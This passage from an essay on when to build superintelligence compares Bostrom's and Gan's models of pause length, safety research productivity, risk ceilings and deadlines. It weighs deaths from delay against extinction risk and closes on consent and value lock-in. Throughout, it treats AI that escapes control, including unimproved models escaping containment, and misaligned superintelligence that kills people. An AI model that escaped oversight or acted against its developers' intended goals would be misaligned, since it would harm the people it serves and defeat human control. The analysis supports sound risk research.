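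By Ord's estimates, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural dangers together carry about a 0.3% risk of existential catastrophe per century. If these were the only dangers left after all progress stopped, the risk would be about 3% over 1,000 years and 96% over 100,000. If existing dangers instead amounted to 0.1% a year, the risk would be 63% over 1,000 years. So stopping all progress for 270 years would be either fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on how much of today's risk comes from technologies that already exist.

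A halt to research would also not stop existing knowledge from spreading. Pathogen-engineering methods that only a few laboratories can use today might become common skills within a century, while the halt prevented anyone from developing vaccines and detectors to protect people. A ban on superintelligence alone avoids this problem as long as other research continues, and that research could include work on making superintelligence safe.

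## How much safety a delay can buy

The stopping rule takes the rate of safety progress as given, but that rate depends on how people use the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled an AI company that pauses improvements to its systems. Gan assumes that the company learns about safety roughly twice as fast as usual if it moves the freed computing power into safety research. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual rate, for example by studying the models it has already released. One pause can therefore produce about four times as much safety progress as another of the same length.

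### What people could do with the time

The most direct use of a delay is technical research, including alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside it). Testing helps by revealing a dangerous system before anyone launches it. Governments could use the time to build institutions, such as outside assessors with the power to stop a launch, or an agreement that keeps rival countries from racing.

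People could also develop protective technologies first. Secure computer networks and early detection of new pathogens might not stop a hostile superintelligence for long, but they would make its first steps harder and would protect people from weaker AI in the meantime. Differential technological development aims to do this, and it doesn't always require a delay. If launch risk falls by 5% a year, postponing the transition by ten years would remove about 40% of the remaining risk. Doubling the rate of safety progress for the ten years before the transition would remove just as much without changing the date.

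Under Gan's assumptions, doubling safety's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 10% would speed up learning about safety by only 21%, and raising it to 100% would speed up learning by a factor of only 2.7. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Safety research is also hard to tell apart from work that makes AI more capable, so a company could relabel some of its ordinary research as safety research to satisfy a regulator.

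Shifting effort towards safety still has an advantage over slowing down, because it does less harm if the extra research turns out to be useless. A company that diverted computing power from its customers to safety research would lose some sales but would not make a catastrophe more likely. Slowing down would increase the risk by keeping the company's dangerous models running for longer.

### Why a late year may be worth more

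Like McAleese, Bostrom expects safety research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer. He expects only moderate progress until there is an AI capable enough to deploy as superintelligence. Researchers could then study the actual system under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

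The table shows one of his schedules. The last column applies it to a system with a 20% launch risk when it first becomes available.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Fall in launch risk per year | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study of the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 14% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Ordinary progress | 5 years | 5% | 8% |
| Slow, fundamental research | No limit | 2% | 6.6% after ten more years |

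Risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years after the system is built. In several of his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists, and at that rate the same reduction would take almost 13 years. On these figures, a year spent with the finished system reduces risk about as much as ten years of earlier work.

How long to pause depends on what is lost by waiting. Bostrom counts the deaths of people who grow old or sick in the meantime and gives later benefits less weight. The next table shows the best pause lengths when launch risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists and then follows the schedule above.

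| Launch risk today | Best pause if the system is 5 years away | Best pause if it is 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | None |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 5 years | 1.3 years |

Several answers fall at exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because safety progress slows sharply at those points. If people could also choose how soon the system arrives, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to build it quickly and then pause before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system would normally take ten years and launch risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years.

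That advice depends heavily on how much waiting harms people alive today. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the background hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, the best pause for a system that arrives with a 20% launch risk is about 33 years. But most of the benefit comes early. The chance of a good outcome rises from 80% with no pause to 89% after 1.3 years, 91% after 6.3 years and 92% after 33 years. Both moral views therefore support waiting the first 1.3 years, but they differ on whether to wait much longer for a gain of less than three percentage points.

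They disagree more sharply about hurrying. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and ordinary safety work cuts the remaining launch risk by 5% a year, another year of work is worthwhile until launch risk falls below about 2%. Someone who takes the impersonal view would therefore have no reason to skip the years before the system exists.

Bostrom chose the rates in his schedule to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured the burst of progress he expects. The burst is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a sketch. But companies will also face the most pressure to launch when they have a finished product. And if weaker but still dangerous AI is already spreading, each month of waiting is more dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

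### Letting tests set the date

In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its launch risk at the time.

Tests like these can identify terrible systems, but they are poor at telling moderately risky ones apart. Ignoring any safety work between tests, a system with a 10% risk is about 1,800 times as likely to pass five tests in a row as one with an 80% risk, but only 1.8 times as likely as one with a 20% risk. After five passes, people would still be unsure whether the risk of catastrophe was 10% or 20%.

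Under the best plan, the launch date now depends on test results. People launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. If the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where the system already exists and progress is faster in the third stage, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off overall because they no longer spend years waiting on systems that look safe.

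The benefits are modest, between 0.06% and 3.6% of expected value across the eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather weak tests. Better tests could be worth much more. But no test helps if a company launches regardless of the result, and a company that has promised investors a product will be tempted to explain failures away.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

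Gan's model covers a shorter period, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project.

Proposals to slow this period down include two commitments. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. A development deadline limits how late each stage of progress may arrive, so that a rival doesn't have time to overtake. Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.8% a month for three leading companies combined, and the deadline at 12 months.

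Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. Without any safety research, just running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Research must therefore halve the danger almost six times.
2. If companies put all their computing power into safety and research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task takes at least 17 months.
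3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and a delay of 12.
4. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. For the first year, companies stop improving AI and use all their computing power for safety. Their computing power doubles every six months, so they have four times as much by the end of the year. They can then carry out the original 18 months of development at the same speed with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

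At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no AI services until development ends after 30 months, and they lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If regulators could rule out productivity below the central estimate, companies could reduce the risk to about 8% by spending 7.5 months working only on safety, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

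Gan takes these inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements or chooses them for illustration, so none of them is a measurement. The most important is the central estimate of productivity, under which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan worked backwards to this number from the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a year's pause. Because the model assumes that a year of delay greatly reduces the risk, it can't be evidence for that claim. It is more useful for showing what follows if the assumption is true, and how little room for error there is if it is too optimistic.

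Some results depend less on the inputs. Gan notes that many forecasters put the full-speed risk far below 75%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%. If the risk and the ceiling shrink by the same proportion, the minimum productivity stays the same. A 10% risk at full speed would then fall to roughly 0.6% under the first plan. The loss to customers is less stable. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers lose 43% of five-year services under the plan, since they wait four years for any.

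### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom recommends pausing just before deployment, whereas in Gan's main scenario a pause is worth most at the very beginning. Gan values a month's pause as

m × A − w,

where m is the proportion of later danger that a month's research removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, A is large and w is tiny, so pausing for a month cuts the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. As development continues, less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more threatening. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good. By the end, running the newest model for a month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe even if nobody improved it.

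The two models disagree partly because they start at different times. Gan's model starts when AI can already do the work of software engineers, which may be only a year or two before the system Bostrom wants to study exists. Gan's central rate of safety progress is 64% a year, close to the 70% that Bostrom expects for a few months once that system exists. An "early" pause in Gan's model is therefore late from today's standpoint, and neither model implies that companies should stop before AI can automate software engineering.

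Bostrom and Gan also disagree on two points. Bostrom expects safety research to become much more productive once the final system is available, but Gan assumes in his main scenario that its productivity never changes. Bostrom treats a system as harmless until someone launches it, while Gan assumes that even a model nobody is improving might escape control.

Gan tested the first assumption. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later models, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to month 9. A pause beginning then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for one that begins at once. The starting month matters much less here than whether companies pause at all.

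The disagreement about containment therefore seems more important. Companies should pause late if they can safely hold a finished system while researchers examine it, and otherwise before they have built anything able to escape. A regulator who is unsure could plan for an early pause and allow more development only after the company has shown that it can contain its current models. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good.

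### Proposals, from months to no fixed limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard catastrophe from superintelligence as almost certain, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reports that their treaty would have no time limit, but that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. If launch risk starts at 99%, in line with their pessimism, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait in the basic timing model is about 78 years if launch risk falls by 5% a year, and 239 years if it falls by 1%. So a ban lasting centuries makes sense for someone who expects a very dangerous launch and slow progress in reducing the risk.

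The public campaign for a ban is fairly large. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in support of a moratorium on superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a much shorter delay. Gan reports Amodei's view that slowing down could give researchers a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that today's models make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago. How much researchers could achieve in two years depends almost entirely on that productivity.

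| Assumption about safety progress | Share of launch risk removed in two years | A 20% launch risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10% | 18% |
| Bostrom's schedule, once the system exists | 50% | 10% |
| Gan's central estimate | 87% | 2.5% |

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder explains in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supports the request but would have gone somewhat further.

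The AI Futures Project has suggested more specific rules, which Gan describes:

- Companies could stop improving their best models for a time.
- They could reserve at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- They could do AI research only with models that are nine months old.
- Outside assessors could hold each company's existential risk below 1% a month.

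The same models also support some arguments against slowing down. Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, reserving computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and using older models would raise it by 17. Both rules would make companies spend longer with dangerous systems without making them any safer. In Bostrom's model, people also die during a delay whom superintelligence might have saved. These arguments are strong against a slowdown with no plan for using the time, but weaker against a pause that moves computing power into safety. A short pause at an early, fairly safe stage would do much harm only if the research were almost useless.

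### Stops and delays in 2026

Governments showed in 2026 that they could interrupt the release of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because they judged it similarly capable.

These cases suggest that even large companies with paying customers can briefly pause deployment. A few weeks could matter at the right moment, since six weeks of study in Bostrom's fastest stage would remove about 13% of launch risk. But keeping a finished model from customers is much easier than stopping work on its successor, because the authorities can see whether a product is on sale, while research continues out of sight. A delay of several weeks is also weak evidence that governments could hold back a whole industry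 for two years, and almost no evidence that they could do so for 270.

The employees' letter, as Fortune quotes it, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of all frontier AI development. Many of its signatories would have to carry out any slowdown, so their judgement deserves some weight.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. One of the most serious is that rivals would carry on. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios reports growing agreement that AI may soon need to slow down, but also that no company can risk stopping alone. Development could also move to less careful countries, to secret projects or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military.

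A leading company could still pause for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, about the length of the most productive stage in his schedule. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer pause would require rivals to agree. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

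A pause can be worthwhile even if it might fail. Suppose a pause that holds would lower launch risk from 20% to 15%, but a rival that cheats would launch first with a 30% risk. The pause lowers expected risk as long as the chance of cheating is below one in three. That threshold would be lower if the rival were more reckless or the gain in safety were smaller.

Another concern is that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, leaving people no time to adapt to weaker systems first. Gan finds that this catch-up could make people safer. A company with more computing power passes through the most dangerous stages faster, so a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. But this holds only if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, and people who worry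 about accumulated hardware think that rushed advances are more dangerous. Limiting the speed of development after the pause would address their concern better. Gan's plan does this by making companies repeat the original pace of development and use their extra computing power for safety.

Enforcing a delay could itself do lasting damage. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control would push the world towards totalitarianism, especially if it covered every country. Inspectors could enforce a short pause by monitoring a limited number of very large data centres, without watching ordinary people. The hardware overhang that worries McAleese would make a long pause much harder to police. If the cost of a computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $240,000 in 30 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this by restricting hardware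 and algorithms too, but governments would then have to police a large part of science and industry.

Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent, either because officials keep extending it or because the public comes to see superintelligence as unthinkable. On the impersonal view, this could be as bad as extinction if a good long-term future depends on superintelligence. A pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would then have to raise the chance of a safe transition by more than two percentage points to be worthwhile. An expiry date reduces this danger, but the pause could then end while launch risk is still high. Governments could instead tie the end of the pause to test results, although Bostrom warns that precise safety standards would be hard to write.

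## What delay costs people who are alive now

Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians who hold the person-affecting view have to weigh safety against speed, because existing people die while they wait. He now puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A delay has little effect on the total number of future lives, which is what matters on the impersonal view, because each generation replaces the last. But on the person-affecting view, new people do not make up for those who die before the arrival of a superintelligence that could have saved them.

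### Now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, because people live to about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

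(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it could not slow ageing, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

If each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now, the limits rise to 98.6% for the long life and 66.7% for the 20 extra years.

This model also covers the choice between a transition in 2056 and one in 2326. Nobody alive today will live to see 2326, so for existing people the slow history is the same as one with no transition, and they can expect 40 more years of life. In the fast history, with a 20% launch risk in 2056, they can expect about 550 more years, even though many of them die before the launch.

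### Why the two moral views give such different dates

If people can choose the date, the stopping rule applies again, but with a different danger from waiting. On the impersonal view, that danger is the background hazard, for example 0.1% a year. For existing people it is mainly ordinary death. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times as high. In Bostrom's model, people should go ahead when launch risk has fallen to

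(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and k is the rate of safety progress. If k is 5%, the acceptable launch risk is about 32%. The impersonal rule gives 2%.

If the launch risk is 20%, launching today gives existing people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. Another year of safety work lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which adds 14 years to that average. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose the 1,120 years they could have expected, which lowers the average by 28 years. The year of waiting itself adds one year of life. Waiting therefore shortens the average person's expected life by about 13 years, so launching at once is better for people alive now.

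On the impersonal view, the best wait at the same launch risk is about 46 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about two-thirds of the people alive today would be dead by then. Average life expectancy for everyone alive today, counted from now, would be about 460 years instead of 1,120.

| Launch risk today | Best wait with a 0.1% extinction hazard | Best wait with a 2.5% death rate |
|---|---|---|
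| 5% | 19 years | None |
| 20% | 46 years | None |
| 50% | 65 years | 9 years |
| 80% | 74 years | 18 years |
| 95% | 78 years | 22 years |

Both views assume the same level of risk from superintelligence and the same speed at which safety research reduces it. The only difference is which deaths count as a reason not to wait.

However, the constant death rate exaggerates the urgency. About 62 million people die each year, which is only 0.8% of the world's population, rather than the 2.5% implied by an average of 40 years left. Most deaths among people alive today will come later. With the 0.8% rate in the formula, the acceptable launch risk falls from 32% to 12%, and people who face a 20% risk should wait for up to ten years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's people will die at a higher rate as they age. The acceptable launch risk is still about six times as high under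 the person-affecting view as under the impersonal view, but going ahead at once is no longer the best choice.

The best wait also depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's model, with a launch risk of 95%, the best wait is 17 years if safety work cuts the risk by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, 16 years at 10% and 5 years at 50%. His table lists 14 years for the 1% case, but his formula gives 31. As on the impersonal view, the best wait is longest when progress is fairly slow.

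### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumption about how people value the extra years. The waits in the next table are his and assume that safety work cuts launch risk by 10% a year. The second column uses his formulas to compare launching now with never launching.

| How people value the years | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait at 20% launch risk | At 50% | At 80% |
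|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards ten times as good | 94% | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

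Discounting makes the largest difference to the now-or-never limit, the highest risk people should accept if the alternative is never having superintelligence. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years counts as 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice what people would have anyway, so they should risk much less for it. Discounting also shrinks the advantage of a 2056 transition with a 20% launch risk over one in 2326, from nearly 14-fold to about 8%.

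If superintelligence also makes life much better, impatience can instead favor launching sooner. People who discount the future care less about living for centuries, but they also want the better life to start sooner. With a safety rate of 10% a year and life twice as good after launch, a 3% discount rate raises the highest risk at which people should launch from 19% to 25%.

As life after the launch gets better, each further improvement adds less to the risk worth accepting. With the same discount rate and safety progress, people should go ahead at a launch risk of up to 25% if life becomes twice as good and 32% if it becomes ten times as good. The figure never exceeds 34%, however good life becomes. This is because when almost everything worth having comes after the launch, the aim is to survive long enough to enjoy it, and a very risky launch is a poor way to do that.

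Each extra year of life is worth less than the last, which makes people more cautious about gambling with the years they have. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He values x years of life at x^0.74, based on research in health economics. Someone with these preferences and 40 years to live would refuse the coin flip if winning gave them 80 years, but accept it if winning gave them more than about 102. Many people would surely refuse that too, so his central assumption may still understate their caution.

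Changing these assumptions together can move the best launch date by decades. If launch risk starts at 80% and safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years with no discounting and 76 years with a 3% discount rate. At the 3% rate, the wait falls to 27 years if life after launch is twice as good, and to less than three months if life is ten times as good. Nobody knows which quality-of-life figure is closest to the truth.

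### Who gains from haste

A worldwide average hides sharp conflicts of interest. With safety progress of 5% a year, a person who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch risk of 66%, while one who expects 60 should accept only 24%. The real difference is even larger, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. That person loses almost nothing by waiting another year, and the launch becomes safer, so self-interest favours waiting for decades, until ageing makes delay dangerous.

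Bostrom warns that if the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait. The launch might then never happen, although competition between countries and companies would probably prevent that.

Many philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and people who are old or sick cannot wait for the odds of a good outcome to improve. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich ones. The gap would be wider if poor countries did not have younger populations, which might otherwise be a reason for them to prefer a later date.

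Old people have few years left but have already lived many, so whether they count as badly off depends on how one measures a life. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a child of ten and an adult of 20 who will both die at 30 unless treated, when only one can receive the treatment and live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the child merely for having lived less so far. Measured by total lifespan, the two have equal claims.

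The measure most favourable to delay is Bostrom's "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that adds little. On this view, old people would have almost nothing to gain or lose from a launch, while young people could lose decades of life, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence on whether a person's eighth century would be worth as much as the first.

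### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans consume about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

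How soon that happens depends on γ, which, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whichever value γ has.

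The second model has a single risk at the start, which is closer to a launch of superintelligence. Jones compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 10%, and then with consumption that immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

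| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ above 1, well-being from consumption has a ceiling. If γ is 2, a year of life for the average American now scores six on Jones's scale, and a year with infinite wealth would score seven. That extra point doesn't justify much risk to the six people already have. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because a second century is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones says extinction risk and lower mortality are in the same units, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

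His result therefore supports part of Bostrom's argument and weakens another part. Wealth alone would justify only a small risk, at least if γ is 2 or more. A large risk is worth taking only if superintelligence greatly extends life or improves it in ways that money cannot.

Jones's model counts people who are born later, so it is not strictly person-affecting. Longer lives can justify large risks even for someone who cares about distant generations. In one of his examples, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their life expectancy doubles the population. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain, provided there would be no later chance to get it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk first.

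### Doubts about the long life

The 97% limit is the best-known number in Bostrom's paper but probably the least useful, because his own refinements change it so much. A 3% discount rate lowers it to 44%, and even a lifespan of a billion years would then raise it only to 45%. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but he still draws a strong conclusion from the simple model. In one version of the paper he calls it "clear" that a reasonably early superintelligence would raise individual life expectancy, though in another he calls it only "plausible".

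The limit also depends on assuming that a success would certainly extend everyone's life. If a successful superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived as long as they would have anyway, the highest acceptable risk without discounting would still be 77%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years. With a 3% discount rate, it would be only 7%. Someone who is impatient and sceptical about life extension should therefore accept nearly as little risk as Jones's model allows for gains in wealth.

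Bostrom expects little help from medicine before superintelligence, partly because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. His model has death rates falling as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully, but the treatments it designs might face similar delays. If they took ten years to reach everyone, more than a fifth of people would die first at his death rate of 2.5% a year.

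Progress against ageing without superintelligence would make waiting much more attractive. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then harm existing people about as much as waiting less than ten years would now. In another of his scenarios, where a finished system carries an 80% risk, the best pause is about 6 years. It rises to 18 years if ordinary medicine has already cut death rates to the level expected after a launch, and to 34 if people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. So people who want to live a long time have a reason to support research on ageing, whatever they think about AI.

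The definition of failure is another problem. Bostrom defines the risk as the chance that AI kills everyone, or more generally as the expected share of people it kills. By that measure, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years is as good as a 3% chance of the same long life for everyone. Jones's model also treats the two as equivalent, though he notes that many people do not. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which on some assumptions would make even certain misalignment tolerable. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, an outcome his models leave out.

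### Children and humanity's survival

An early critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

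His answer about parents and children works only for relatives who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points out that the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. The omission matters because existing people can care about humanity's survival without accepting the impersonal view. A parent may want grandchildren, and a scientist may want others to continue the work.

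Even moderate concern of this kind can change the best launch date. In one example, the launch risk is 20%, safety progress is 5% a year, the background hazard is 0.1% and the death rate is Bostrom's 2.5%. Someone who cares only about their own lifespan should then launch at once. Someone who values humanity's long-term survival as much as about 1,400 extra years of their own life should be almost indifferent between launching now and waiting briefly. At twice that value, the best wait is about eight years, and at ten times, it is about 33. Bostrom's result therefore depends on people alive now caring no more about humanity's future than about their own extended lives.

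How much people care about future generations is hard to say. One commenter on Bostrom's paper took falling birth rates as a sign that most people give priority to themselves and the relatives they already have. But people can choose to have one child instead of three without being willing to accept human extinction. Another commenter observed that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have gambled everything on very slight hopes of immortality and might have ended humanity long ago. A defender could answer that those hopes were never realistic. If they had been, though, then under the strict person-affecting view those generations should have taken the gamble, without giving any weight to the people alive today.

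### Consent

Häggström finds it especially troubling that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects most would find it absurd even to be asked. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a large risk of death on people on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes the support of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

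Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause". By limiting the paper to existing people, Bostrom can argue for haste and later say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the argument literally. As evidence that the argument is reckless, he says it sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's tables, that happens only when safety research achieves nothing and people do not discount the future.

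Bostrom had already answered similar complaints in the discussion of his paper. He said it was plausible that people would quote it loosely in favour of acceleration, as the early critic predicted. He added that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision without settling who should make it. He expects the actual decision process to be less legitimate than it could be, so he thinks it useful to ask how people with different interests should try to influence it.

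That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient who refuses an operation does not stop other patients from having theirs. With superintelligence, an 80-year-old who cannot wait and a 20-year-old who would rather wait must live with the same launch date. Bostrom's analysis of old and young people shows that no date is best for both. A majority vote would give existing people a say, but it would not protect a minority who refused the risk, and future generations would have no vote.

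## How timing affects which values shape the future

The timing model treats every successful transition as equally good. But humanity could survive for a billion years under a comfortable dictatorship or in a free society where people live far better, and the date of the transition might affect which of these happens.

Even a slight effect of this kind would matter more than the resources lost by waiting. The table compares a lasting 1% improvement in an otherwise good future with the loss from a century's delay, according to three of the earlier calculations.

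| How the delay loses value | Share lost in a century | A lasting 1% improvement is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach | 1 in 50 million | 500,000 times as much |
| One century less on a flat, billion-year plateau | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 times as much |
| One century less of cubic growth over a billion years | 1 in 2.5 million | 25,000 times as much |

A lasting 1% decline would outweigh the lost resources by the same factors, so these figures are not a reason for either speed or delay. They matter only if a change in values could last for most of that time.

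### How values could become permanent

Most changes in values do not last. Religions split, dynasties fall and each generation rejects some of its parents' beliefs, so a reform made in 2056 might have no predictable effect a million years later. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, argues that values could still settle eventually, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it stops in one slot. Advanced AI might remove three limits that have so far kept rulers from holding on to control of the future: they die, they cannot choose what the next generation will believe, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death.

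MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when considerable uncertainty about its long-run future narrows to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world through superintelligence, its government might be very different a thousand years later, but which country had won could still matter a great deal.

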